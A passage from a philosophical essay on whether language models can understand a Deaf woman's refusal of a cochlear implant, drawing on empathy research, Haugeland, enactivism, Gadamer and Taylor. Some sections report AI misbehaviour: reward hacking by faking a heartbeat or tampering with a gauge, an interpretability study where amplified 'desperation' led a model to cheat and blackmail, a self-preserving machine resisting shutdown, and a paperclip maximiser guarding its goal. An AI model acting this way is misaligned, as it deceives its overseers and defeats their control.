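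They also list the dangers. It is dishonest to offer people such a system without telling them what it is. Users could get so used to tireless sympathy that their friends' sympathy seems grudging, or lose the habit of comforting one another. And a system that sympathises unconditionally may encourage people in selfish or harmful behaviour. Ana could not judge from unconditional sympathy whether the system had understood her. If it says her decision makes perfect sense, but would have said the same had she accepted the implant, its approval does not depend on her reasons.

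### Whether having been there helps

Simulation theory suggests that people who have been through something should be better at reading others who are going through it. Psychologists can test this by measuring *empathic accuracy*, which is how closely one person's account of another's thoughts and feelings matches the other's own report. Sara Hodges and colleagues (2010) had new mothers, women pregnant with their first child, and women who had never been pregnant watch films of other new mothers talking about motherhood. The mothers who watched felt more concern for the women in the films than the other viewers did, but they were no better at working out what those women had been thinking. Goldie would have predicted roughly this result, because a mother who thinks back to her first weeks with a baby is remembering her own experience rather than the other woman's.

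Shared hardship can even make people less sympathetic. Rachel Ruttan and colleagues (2015) found that people who had come through an ordeal such as unemployment or bullying judged someone failing to cope with the same ordeal more harshly than people who had never faced it did. They tended to remember that they had managed but not how hard it had been. A woman who had struggled through a year of training with her implant, and was glad of it, might be a poor judge of Ana's refusal.

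Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) compared imagining another person's view with asking about it. In a long series of experiments, they told participants to put themselves in someone else's place, for instance to guess a partner's preferences or judge an emotion from a face. This did not make participants more accurate overall, but talking to the other person did. The result supports Goldie's advice about presents. It is also encouraging for the use of language models, which can ask Ana questions without having lived her life, but it doesn't help with a patient like S, who can't answer.

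These studies suggest that not sharing a particular experience is less of a handicap than people assume, but they can't show that a system could do without experience altogether. The women who had never been pregnant had presumably been exhausted and frightened before, and could draw on that. And the researchers tested whether people could identify thoughts, feelings and preferences, which is different from knowing what an experience is like.

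Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) ran one of the more direct tests of models. They had people describe a situation in their own lives and compared how well a chatbot and other people detected the writers' emotions. The chatbot did better. This is more informative than a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding because the person who had the feelings supplied the correct answer. But recognising that someone is sad or afraid is much easier than working out what an implant means to Ana, and the writers had already chosen the details that made their feelings clear.

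### The same words under another name

According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, readers rate text written by AI as more empathic than text written by people, but they rate a text as less empathic when they believe AI wrote it. In the best-known early study, health professionals compared answers from ChatGPT and from volunteer doctors to medical questions on an internet forum. The share of answers they rated highly for empathy was almost ten times as large for ChatGPT as for the doctors. Tagesson and Stenseke describe this result less precisely, reporting that the health professionals found the AI's answers almost ten times as empathetic. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer than the doctors'.

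Those raters were not the patients. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) also used outside readers, who found AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew who had written each reply. Yin and her colleagues instead asked the people who received the messages. Recipients felt more heard after reading AI messages than human ones, but less heard when they thought a message came from AI.

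Perry has since studied the effect of the label with Matan Rubin and others. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that their participants preferred human responses, especially ones that expressed shared feeling and care rather than only understanding. Some would wait days or weeks for a person's reply instead of getting a chatbot's immediately. Participants' positive feelings also faded if they suspected that a person had used AI to help write the reply.

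Valuing the same words less when an AI wrote them can be reasonable rather than prejudiced, because the source of a sentence can affect what a reader can learn from it. When a friend writes "my heart sank when I read this", he is reporting something that happened to him. If a model writes it, probably nothing of the kind happened, so Ana would be right to value the sentence less. But "you seem to dread the training more than the surgery" is true or false regardless of who wrote it, so the label gives her no reason to reject it without checking. The preference that BFHU describes was strongest for shared feeling and care, where the source matters most.

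What people believe about the source of a response can also raise their ratings of its empathy, even when the system is no better. Tagesson and Stenseke describe an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Participants who believed it cared found it more empathetic, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated system.

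### Feeling understood

Someone can feel understood without being understood, even by another person. Maibom reports that satisfaction in close relationships correlates with how much each partner *thinks* the other tends to take their perspective, not with how accurately partners read each other. She suggests that people may feel understood because someone is trying to understand them. It is reasonable to value that effort, but Ana's question was whether the system understands why she refused.

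Suppose one model tenderly writes to Ana about how painful it must have been to give up the chance of hearing her partner's voice. She might be touched until she remembered that she had never wanted to hear it. Another model writes that she seems to have weighed months of drills against a life that already worked, and asks whether that is right. The second reply is less comforting, but it is closer to her reasons and easier to correct.

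The better reply depends on what Ana needs. Schaich Borg and Read distinguish a service that answers medical questions, where empathy mainly has to keep patients willing to listen and ask again, from long-term care, where patients may need to feel that somebody truly cares about them. They also note that a misguided attempt at empathy can still show concern. That may be enough when Ana is having a bad day, but not when she wants help with a decision, because a model that has misread her may gently argue for the wrong option.

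Some therapists say that only the person receiving a response can judge whether it was empathic. Ana is the best judge of whether a reply describes her reasons correctly, but the warmth she feels on reading it is poor evidence that it does. She would learn more by checking whether it says anything specific about her that would be false of another woman who refused.

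## Whether understanding requires having something at stake

A model can send Ana a specific, correct reply even though nothing in its own existence depends on interpreting her correctly. The American philosopher John Haugeland thought this lack of stakes was the real obstacle to machine understanding. He wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He meant that nothing matters to them, and he thought a reader to whom nothing matters can't follow even fairly simple stories.

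### The rat and the translator

Haugeland's essay "Understanding Natural Language" builds up to this claim through easier tasks, which Lemelin (2025) reviews in *Haugeland's understanding* (*Continental Philosophy Review*). One is to recognize that "it" means the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." The grammar allows either reading, so the reader has to rely on knowledge of raincoats. Another is to follow a detective story, where the importance of a remark depends on a plot the reader has to guess at. Programs of the time did badly at both. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT read the raincoat sentence correctly and could explain why the other reading made no sense. He accepts that current models appear to handle all of these easier tasks.

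The last demand concerns the reader's self. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's course notes on the essay, quotes one of Haugeland's stories. A friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around the campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. So, "very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German words for "sheepish" variously suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. To pick the right one, a translator has to see that the woman was embarrassed.

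The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To follow the story, a reader has to grasp the woman's embarrassment.
2. Only someone with a sense of their own self, as something that matters to them and can suffer an injury, can grasp embarrassment.
3. Computers have no such sense of self.
4. Therefore computers cannot follow the story.
5. Everyday conversation is full of embarrassment, pride and guilt, so computers cannot follow most of that either.

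Haugeland qualified the claim about computers with "at present". He was firmer about everyday conversation, because engineers hoped to deal with ordinary English before literature. Ana's remark about dinner ("so you can imagine what dinner is like") suggests he was right about this. It is an ordinary thing to type, and it depends on what her evenings mean to her.

The weak point in Haugeland's argument is the claim that only someone with a self to injure can grasp embarrassment. Haugeland judged whether readers had understood a text by whether they could answer the questions it would enable competent people to answer. A current language model can choose the German word for "bashful" and explain why the applause made the moment both worse and better. So either the model has a self it cares about, which few people believe, or a reader can grasp embarrassment well enough to translate it without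 having such a self.

Lemelin keeps the conclusion by giving up the test. He prefers what he calls a *transformative* view to an *additive* one, on which a person and a model share the same ability to interpret a text and the person has something extra, such as a sense of self. He adapts the term "transformative" from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason changes what human perception is, rather than being added to the perception we share with animals. Lemelin thinks that caring about one's own life similarly changes what reading is, so a person and a model may produce the same translation using different abilities. People often reply that a plane flies without flapping its wings, but Lemelin denies that the comparison works for understanding.

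This protects Haugeland's claim from any evidence about what models can write, but makes it much harder to defend. If two translators choose the same word, give the same reasons, and would agree about every other story too, anyone who says that only one of them can read has to explain what the difference is.

### Caring about being wrong

Haugeland later explained more fully what giving a damn involves. He came to think that understanding requires the ability to take responsibility, a view he discusses with Pagondiotis in the 2006 interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*.

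Haugeland's argument starts from *intentionality*, the property of being about something. A belief can be about Ana only if it can be wrong about her, and Ana herself has to be what makes it right or wrong. Scientists keep the possibility of being wrong open by making claims that an experiment could contradict. When theory and experiment conflict, someone has to care, or they would have no reason to resolve the conflict. Hard work usually resolves it, but occasionally nothing does, and then a responsible scientist has to face giving up the whole theory, along with the career built on it. Lemelin quotes Haugeland's question: "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?"

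Suppose a friend believes that Ana refused the implant out of loyalty to other Deaf people. Then Ana mentions that she once encouraged a Deaf colleague to get one. If the friend cares about understanding her, this will bother him, and he may have to admit that he has misunderstood her for years. If he doesn't care much, he will explain it away.

Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, describes what can happen when nobody cares. A computer is in charge of a patient, and its instructions define success as detecting a heartbeat. It could succeed by installing a machine that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A person who cared would realise that the sound now had nothing to do with the patient and would rush to check on him. Spivak stresses that the carer doesn't have a perfect definition of the patient's welfare either, but is ready to drop any definition that stops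 fitting him.

This is a different idea from the one in the rat story. Embarrassment requires having something of your own to lose, while responsibility in Haugeland's sense requires a commitment to getting things right. People can have either without much of the other. A gambler who has bet his savings on a horse has a lot to lose but may believe anything that encourages him, while a retired archivist with little to lose may spend a week correcting a date in a footnote nobody will read.

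A machine might have something like the archivist's commitment. A language model can notice that the story about the colleague doesn't fit its explanation, and withdraw the explanation. Haugeland was "quite confident" that computers could never take responsibility. He argued that a person can tell what they are told to do from what they ought to do, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. This fits software written rule by rule better than it fits language models, because what they say about Ana depends on parameters that nobody wrote as rules, and they do refuse some instructions. Haugeland's defenders can say that a refusal is only a product of training. But people's consciences are also partly products of their upbringing, so the defenders would need to explain why training rules out responsibility and upbringing doesn't.

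The opposite failing is more worrying in practice. A model that drops its explanation as soon as Ana sounds annoyed is no more guided by her reasons than the stubborn friend is.

### Hammers, bodies and bacteria

Haugeland took much of this from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that people perceive things as already mattering to them, rather than perceiving neutral objects first and then attaching a value to them. A carpenter at work treats a hammer as something to drive nails with, and he notices its weight and shape mainly when it is too heavy or it breaks. Things strike him as useful, missing or in the way because he is trying to do something, and ultimately because it matters to him who he is. Heidegger called this structure *care*. A candlelit restaurant that a hearing guest may find cosy strikes Ana as a place where it is hard to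 follow what her friends are signing.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus used such ideas to argue against artificial intelligence, and the body was central to his argument. In one of his examples, you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake. For a moment you taste neither. Then the meal in front of you suggests milk, and only then you can tell whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus thought that people understand details through a sense of the whole situation, which they have because they are doing something in it. He thought a digital computer would have to start with definite facts and add them up. He suggested that "an involved, self-moving, material body" distinguishes people from machines.

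Some of Dreyfus's evidence has not held up. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin to build a machine that would type out whatever anyone dictated to it, since the way we hear a sound depends on the meaning we expect. Phones now do this quite well without having bodies in his sense, so a machine doesn't need a body to be sensitive to context. His failed prediction doesn't affect Heidegger's point that a situation matters to the people in it because they are trying to do something there.

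According to the *enactive* view in cognitive science, things begin to matter in much simpler creatures. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that every organism is concerned with its own continued existence, because it lasts only as long as it exchanges matter with its surroundings. Evan Thompson uses the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only for something that needs to eat, so its value comes from the bacterium's way of life and not from chemistry alone. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that because staying alive is all or nothing but things matter by degrees, an organism must also be able to register that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and respond.

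Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent in this sense and apply them to language models. First, an agent has to produce and maintain itself. A model doesn't, and its activity doesn't even directly affect it, so its parameters are ordinarily the same after a conversation with Ana as before. Second, an agent's goals have to be its own, but developers choose what a model's training rewards. Third, an agent has to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Models partly fail this condition, since they ordinarily act only when somebody writes to them. Barandiaran and Almendros call such a model a "library-that-talks".

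Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, apply this to conversation. On the enactive account, two people make sense of something together while each remains independent, with needs of their own, and the friction between them helps both to learn. If Ana told a friend about the same problem for the eleventh time, he might get tired of it, start to worry about her, or look for a way to describe it differently without hurting her. A chatbot can keep the same tone for as long as she likes, and its developers or users can set it up to agree with her. Cuffari and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots sometimes resist, for instance when a user insists that the earth is flat, but they don't think this is the same kind of friction. They suggest that the human ends up doing more of the work of making meaning.

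This describes well what can go wrong when Ana talks to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that an interpreter has to be alive. A bacterium has its life at stake but doesn't understand cochlear implants. To explain how people understand more than bacteria do, enactivists add bodies, other people and language, and these additions seem to explain most of how anyone understands Ana. An enactivist will say that words about loss are empty for a being that can't lose anything. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute, and the example of the bacterium doesn't settle it.

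When Ana turned down the implant, she was protecting a way of living in which she knows who she is, rather than her life. Haugeland's account fits her choice better than the example of the bacterium does. According to Lemelin, the "death" that matters in Haugeland's reading of Heidegger is the collapse of the norms and ways of living through which someone makes sense of the world and themselves.

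### Judges who could be defendants

In law, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) also want those who judge to have something at stake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they argue that people who judge others should be liable to face judgement themselves, and that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which gives her decision a sense of "there but for the grace of god" and makes judgement a form of self-rule. They think this is one of the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim that juries came about because of it.

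Suppose an AI system had to decide whether Ana should lose a disability benefit because she had refused the implant. She could object that the system will never depend on a benefit, and her objection would stand even if the decision were correct. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that the case for human judgement would still hold even if machines became better judges by every utilitarian measure. They add that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

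Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, people who could face those burdens might write the system's rules and hear appeals. Mercy is harder to replace. A judge may be lenient because she sees her own weakness in a defendant, while a machine without such weaknesses could only apply a rule about when to reduce a sentence. But she may still have misunderstood the defendant, whose weakness may not be much like hers.

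These are good reasons not to give a machine authority over Ana, but weaker reasons to think that it can't understand her. Role reversal also requires very little similarity between the judge and the person being judged. A hearing judge could never have Ana's childhood, but she qualifies because the same courts could decide her own case.

### How much an interpreter needs to lose

If an interpreter had to have the same stakes as Ana, her surgeon and her hearing mother could not understand her, and hardly anyone could follow Haugeland's own examples. In one of these, a fable by Aesop, a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer cuts off the snake's tail. When the farmer later offers to make peace, the snake refuses because neither of them can ever forget their loss. Readers without children can follow this, and at most they need to have had something they could not replace.

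A more plausible requirement is that an interpreter must have *some* stakes, enough to know what it means for something to matter. This is hard to test on people because almost everyone has some. Even people with psychopathy, who can recognize feelings they rarely share, have plenty to lose.

The nearest thing to a test may be the case of a patient whom the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a brain tumour, along with damaged tissue in his frontal lobes, and afterwards he showed very little emotion, even about his own misfortunes. He did well in laboratory tests that asked him to think of several ways to handle an awkward social situation, predict what each would lead to, and reason about moral dilemmas. But after listing sensible options in one of the tests, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. In daily life he repeatedly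 made ruinous decisions, and he could spend an afternoon working out how best to sort some papers.

Elliot's case suggests that someone can go on explaining and predicting human behaviour even when very little moves him. He seems to have lost the sense of which consideration should count most right now. That is close to the difference between the doctor who has "sign language: very important" in his notes and the mother who brings it up without being asked. But Elliot had cared about things for more than thirty years before his operation, and he may have been relying on what he learned then. A language model relies on what other people learned by caring about things, and nobody has shown whether this is an adequate substitute.

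Having something at stake can also hinder understanding. Ana's partner probably sees better than anyone what signing at home is worth, because the partner would lose it too. For the same reason, the partner may not want to hear that Ana was tempted by the implant. Courts bar judges from cases in which they have a personal interest because of this problem. But a judge with nothing to gain from a case still has a life in which things matter. Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*, an eighteenth-century ideal, likewise has no stake in a quarrel but can enter into the feelings of both sides.

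A language model has no shared home to protect, so it could be useful to Ana when everyone close to her is too involved. But it isn't neutral, because even if the model has no interest in how the conversation goes, the company behind it does. Cuffari and colleagues point out that companies design commercial chatbots so that people will want to use them.

### Building a machine that can come to harm

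Damasio has since proposed giving machines stakes of their own. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) think an intelligent machine should have an overriding goal of its own, to preserve itself. Their model is *homeostasis*, the process by which organisms keep conditions such as temperature within survivable limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the idea is that a robot that could sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide its efforts to survive. The proposal uses soft materials because a body that can tear gives the robot something to protect.

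A toy example shows both the appeal of the idea and the difficulty. Suppose a robot works best with its battery at 80%. Its designers define its "distress" as the square of the difference between its charge and 80, and reward it by the amount its distress falls. Charging from 30% to 40% cuts distress from 2,500 to 1,600, for a reward of 900. Charging from 70% to 80% cuts it from 100 to 0, for a reward of only 100. The same amount of electricity is worth more to the robot when its battery is low, much as sugar is worth more to a hungry animal.

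But a thermostat also reduces the distance between a reading and a target, and nobody thinks it minds the cold. The robot could also earn its reward by tampering with the battery gauge. Spivak considers a similar case, an AI system that looks after the servers it runs on. For the system to care about the servers, he says, their decline would have to bother it, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. He doesn't know how to specify this. Evolution produced it over billions of years, because organisms with misleading feelings, or feelings they could easily ignore, tended not to survive. Spivak still expects someone to build a machine that cares. An enactivist would be more doubtful about the toy robot, because its designers chose the 80% target and would have to repair the robot when it broke.

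Even a robot that really dreaded a puncture might not understand Ana much better. To have stakes like hers, it would need to belong somewhere and care what other people thought of it. Such a machine might also resist being switched off, and if it could suffer, its makers could wrong it. Those risks seem large compared with the benefit of a better understanding of embarrassment.

### Desperation inside a language model

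Existing models may already have something that functions partly as caring does, although nobody designed it to. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm, across many contexts, much as the Golden Gate Bridge feature represented the bridge. These patterns affected the model's behavior. When the researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and, in a staged scenario, to resort to blackmail. The researchers speak of "functional emotions" and say that their findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

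This goes further than the doctor's note, which has no effect until he reads it. Suppose Ana describes her years of speech lessons, and a representation of sadness steers the model away from a cheerful list of training programmes. The representation would then have done some of what a friend's sympathy would do, without anyone asking about her feelings. Researchers would have to check whether this happens in conversations like hers.

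However, the representations mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be Ana's or a fictional character's. They aren't a lasting record of how things are going for the model itself. The cheating also looks like the fault that Spivak described. A program that passes its tests by a trick still doesn't work, just as a recording of a heartbeat doesn't keep a patient alive. Desperate people cheat too, so the model's behaviour is humanlike in this respect. A functionalist could fairly say that the model has part of caring, because it has states that change its priorities. But it seems to lack a steady concern for a particular person or thing, which would make it drop a trick that did them no good.

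### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Many AI safety researchers assume that a machine could understand human values completely and still be indifferent to them. The best-known basis for this assumption is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The stock example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might study human values in detail, but only to stop people from interfering.

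Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" argues that a machine could know what we meant by our instructions and still not act on it. He is answering people who think a really intelligent machine would not do anything terrible by taking instructions too literally, because it would know what we meant. Bensinger replies that the machine would act on the goals it has, and that learning what we meant would not change them. Its programmers would have to make it act on our meaning, but by the time it was clever enough to work out that meaning, it would already be running on whatever goals they had managed to give it. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text before developers train them as assistants, which changes the order of events, but they could still learn about those values without adopting them.

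If Haugeland is right, it seems the genie wouldn't know after all, but the conflict is smaller than it appears. The paperclip machine does give a damn about paperclips, since its project can fail and it would go to enormous lengths to prevent that. If any stakes are enough, the machine meets the requirement and can understand people without caring about them, as a human torturer can.

The two sides do conflict if understanding human values requires stakes like ours, or some concern for the people who hold those values. They also conflict over Haugeland's later view that a responsible agent must be able to give up even its deepest commitments when they stop making sense. Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent would normally protect its final goal from change. By Haugeland's standard, a machine that could never question its goal wouldn't really understand even paperclips. That conclusion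 is strange, because such a machine could plan better than anyone alive.

Haugeland's defenders can no longer claim that a machine's indifference will show in its performance. In 1979 it was reasonable to expect a computer with no self to injure to mistranslate "sheepishly", but today's models can translate it correctly. They can still say that such a machine doesn't appreciate what embarrassment is to the person who feels it. But that isn't reassuring, because a system that reliably predicts what people want and fear is just as dangerous whether or not we call that understanding.

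The safety researchers should give up the word "completely". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so his thesis requires only a functional understanding of human values. It does not show that an indifferent machine would know what it is like to love a language, or would see the loss of one as more than a very bad outcome for somebody. This difference might matter in practice, because a machine that has learned human values as a pattern in what people say could go wrong in a situation nobody has written about, where someone who shared those values would notice that the pattern no longer fit. Better training may remove such errors, and researchers can look for them.

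Even if it did, Ana would also have to worry about what developers train a model to do. A model could explain perfectly why she refused and how much her evenings with Deaf friends mean to her, and its developers could still have trained it to use that information to keep her typing instead of going out.

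## How the interpreter's history and social position shape the reading

Two people who care equally about Ana may still read her refusal differently because their assumptions differ. Her surgeon learned his in medical school, and her Deaf friends formed theirs over years of dealing with hearing people. A language model gets its assumptions from its training text and its developers' choices. Philosophers disagree about how far such assumptions limit what an interpreter can understand, and whether some are better to start from than others.

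### Why an interpreter needs prejudices

In *Truth and Method* (1960), Gadamer argued that all understanding depends on many judgements made in advance, which he called "prejudices" without implying that they were bad. Ana's surgeon would not notice that her refusal needs explaining if he didn't already assume that patients want what medicine can offer and that hearing is worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gadamer accused Enlightenment thinkers of a "prejudice against prejudice". They were right that people should think for themselves, but wrong to conclude that tradition could not also be a source of truth.

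Many of the surgeon's prejudices are older than he is. In 1880 a congress of educators in Milan, almost all of them hearing, resolved that schools should teach deaf children through speech instead of sign, and many schools did so for most of the following century. The surgeon may never have heard of the congress, but if he assumes that a deaf person who speaks has done better than one who signs, he has inherited part of its outlook. The same outlook probably influenced Ana's childhood speech lessons. Gadamer called this continuing influence *effective history* and thought that nobody could become fully aware of it.

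The surgeon's *horizon* is the range of what he can understand from where he stands, and it can move. Suppose he expects Ana to say that the operation frightens her, but she says that her life doesn't lack anything. This makes no sense to him if hearing is simply a good thing that she is missing, so either she is mistaken or his assumption is wrong. He asks her more, and begins to suspect that he values hearing largely because everyone he loves talks. Ana may change as well. She had taken his offer as contempt, but learns that he was thinking of a patient who slept through a fire alarm. Gadamer called this a *fusion of horizons*. They don't have to agree, but each can now understand something they couldn't before.

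Gadamer's standard also requires the interpreter to take what people say as a claim that might be true. A surgeon who merely notes that "Deaf people do not regard deafness as a lack" has not yet understood Ana. He has to consider whether she is right, and the answer may affect how he thinks about his own life. This is one reason Gadamer was not a relativist. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* describes his approach as rejecting both subjectivism and relativism.

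The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that people can appear to reach an understanding because one side has more power. If Ana nods along because the surgeon is busy and important, he may feel that their horizons have fused. Gadamer describes good conversation well, but he gives the participants no sure way to tell whether they are having one.

### Disability or community

The philosopher Charles Taylor, who drew on Gadamer, argued in his 1971 essay "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" that how people describe their own actions partly determines what those actions are. Marking a slip of paper counts as voting only among people who have some notion of choosing freely between options. An observer without that notion could record every movement of the pencil and still not recognize that anyone had voted.

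The meaning of Ana's refusal depends in the same way on how it is described. If she thinks of deafness as a disability that doctors can partly relieve, she has turned down a treatment, and people will want to know why. If she thinks of herself as a member of the Deaf community, she has gone on living as before, and accepting the implant would have been the step that needed a reason. The hospital's form, with its box for "declined", fits the first description much better.

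The descriptions available to her can affect the feeling itself as well as the name she gives it. If she had grown up among hearing people and never come across the idea of a Deaf community, she might have refused the same operation and felt ashamed of being difficult. If she later met people who defended such refusals, she might feel relieved, or angry that she had ever been ashamed.

The two descriptions overlap. Many Deaf people rely on disability law to get interpreters, and some campaigners use "disability" to mean the disadvantages society imposes on people whose bodies differ from the norm. If Ana used the word in a message, a model would have to work out which sense she meant, or ask her.

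In another essay, "Understanding and Ethnocentricity", Taylor rejected what he called the *incorrigibility thesis*, which says that an interpreter has to accept people's accounts of themselves as final. Suppose Ana says that her mother had nothing to do with her decision, but gets angry about implants only when her mother mentions them. A friend suggests that Ana was also refusing to be the daughter who finally gets fixed. The friend's interpretation goes beyond anything Ana has said, but it starts from things she cares about and explains why she might have left her mother out. If Ana recognises herself in it, the refusal will mean something slightly different to her from then on.

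An interpreter who corrects people like this can easily end up replacing their terms with his own. Taylor's remedy was a "language of perspicuous contrast", in which both outlooks appear as possible ways to live. In the surgeon's terms she rejects treatment, while in her own she rejects the speech-only ideal. But they could both accept that being at ease with other people depends on speech in some lives and on sign in others, and that the implant mainly serves lives of the first kind.

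Language models are quite good at writing sentences like that one. They are more likely to go wrong by treating Ana's description as a misunderstanding to clear up, or by adopting whatever description she typed last without examining it, which would treat her as incorrigible in Taylor's sense.

### Whether a language model has a horizon

Pinell (2024) draws on Gadamer to argue that generative language models have not acquired natural language. As Razeghi summarises the argument in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), models lack grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. For Gadamer, speaking a language means dealing with the world alongside other people and passing on what they have made of it, and a system can produce fluent sentences without doing either.

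Appealing to "genuine understanding" can't settle the matter, because people disagree about whether models have it. Gadamer adds tradition to the usual list, and here the case is less clear than it looks. His German word for tradition, *Überlieferung*, literally means a handing over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belonging to a tradition primarily means taking part in handing things down and transforming them, rather than having a certain cultural or ethnic heritage. A language model's parameters come largely from writing that people have handed down. People then read, repeat and publish what the model writes, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models, so the model takes part in tradition in a thin sense.

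Gadamer also requires that what an interpreter learns can hold true for the interpreter's own life, and an AI model seems not to meet this requirement. The surgeon can ask whether he too has overrated hearing, but that question doesn't apply to a model that has never heard anything and has no life in sign or speech.

Razeghi, a computer scientist, reserves the word "understanding" for people situated in history and calls the model's contribution "artificial interpretation". A model proposes a reading, and a person then has to question it, compare it with others and take responsibility for using it. This is more a decision about words and accountability than an argument about what machines could do, and Razeghi says that whether models understand is not his central question. But he does think a model has an "artificial horizon", made up of its prompt, the documents it can search and the rules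 it has to follow. If a hospital told a model to answer as a medical information service, and a Deaf association told the same model to answer as a peer adviser, Ana's story would prompt quite different questions in each case.

In *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, Zaghouani (2026) traces a model's horizon to its training data. A model interprets text through the statistical regularities of its corpus, which Zaghouani calls a distorted analogue of the way history affects a human reader. He cites tests in which Naous and colleagues gave models Arabic sentences to complete about food, drink and people's names. The models, including those tuned for Arabic, disproportionately chose Western answers. He also cites a study by Sukiennik and colleagues that compared ten models with survey data from 20 countries. Wherever the models came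 from, they matched American values better than those of their home countries. A model can therefore be fluent in a community's language and still interpret it as an outsider would. These studies did not test Deaf culture, but a model might well discuss it fluently from a hearing point of view.

In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) take a more generous view, saying that generative AI systems do interpret, though differently from people. Their evidence includes *self-attention*, the mechanism most current language models use to adjust their representation of each token, at each layer of the network, based on other tokens in the text. If Ana mentions years of speech lessons and then writes that an implant would make her tired, the lessons affect how the model represents "tired". Kommers and his colleagues compare this with how Dilthey's interpreter moves between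 the parts and the whole.

The comparison works for the words on the page. But in Gadamer's version the interpreter's presuppositions are also open to revision, whereas self-attention leaves the model's parameters, where its presuppositions mostly lie, unchanged. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes context in the sense of the world in which people live from the numerical relations between pieces of text, which it proposes to call "co-text". A model computes over co-text. It has Ana's sentences about dinner but wasn't at the dinner, though the same is true of anyone who only reads her letters.

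Ana types out her story without asking for a particular outlook, so she gets whatever reading the model produces by default. The model could also answer as a surgeon, a Deaf activist or somebody's grandmother, but that flexibility is only a limited objection to saying it has a single horizon. Kommers and colleagues point out that every interpretation comes from some perspective, yet chat systems often appear to speak from none. Ana can see that her surgeon is a hearing man in a white coat and allow for it, but she has much less to go on with the model.

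### What a conversation leaves behind

The surgeon may treat his next deaf patient differently because of what Ana told him, but the model's parameters are fixed, so it will ordinarily respond to the next Deaf woman with the same assumptions it had with Ana. Those assumptions also become outdated. A model that learned from older texts may still use "hearing-impaired", a term that hearing people once thought polite and many Deaf people now dislike.

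The model may still be able to understand her. What she writes changes how it reads her later messages, even if that revision doesn't last. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, could follow a conversation but forgot it soon afterwards. Such conversations didn't change him in the way Gadamer had in mind, but it seems wrong to say that he understood nothing he was told after the surgery. His case shows that understanding doesn't require a lasting change, but not that it is possible without a lived history, since he still brought the horizon of a man who had lived for 27 years.

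Many AI systems now have a memory, which usually means software saves notes about a user and adds them to later prompts. If the notes include that Ana does not regard deafness as a loss, the model could avoid the same mistake next week. The note would help it understand Ana but not other Deaf people, and the model might apply it too rigidly if she changed her mind.

Further training changes the model's parameters, so it can affect how the model reads everyone. If developers trained it on many conversations in which Deaf users corrected it, its default reading would probably improve. The effect would be much like the surgeon's change of outlook, but he changed his mind because Ana's answer seemed right to him, whereas the developers would have decided which corrections counted. Whether a model could ever be persuaded as the surgeon was depends on whether it has beliefs, but a system would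 come closer if it weighed the corrections itself and kept only those that made better sense of what people told it.

Ana may change even though the model does not. Razeghi worries that users will gradually align their horizons with the model's. One hearing surgeon with a fixed outlook affects a few hundred patients. A popular model could spread the same outlook to millions of people, each of whom would think they were having a private conversation.

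### How models retell a life

Researchers can test models for a default outlook by asking them to summarise what people say about themselves. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used interviews in which Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. The interviews were not online, so the models could not have learned from them. The researchers dropped the interviews they could not process automatically, which left 154, averaging about 3,500 words each. Of the study's participants, 57% were white and 43% Black, and nearly two-thirds were women.

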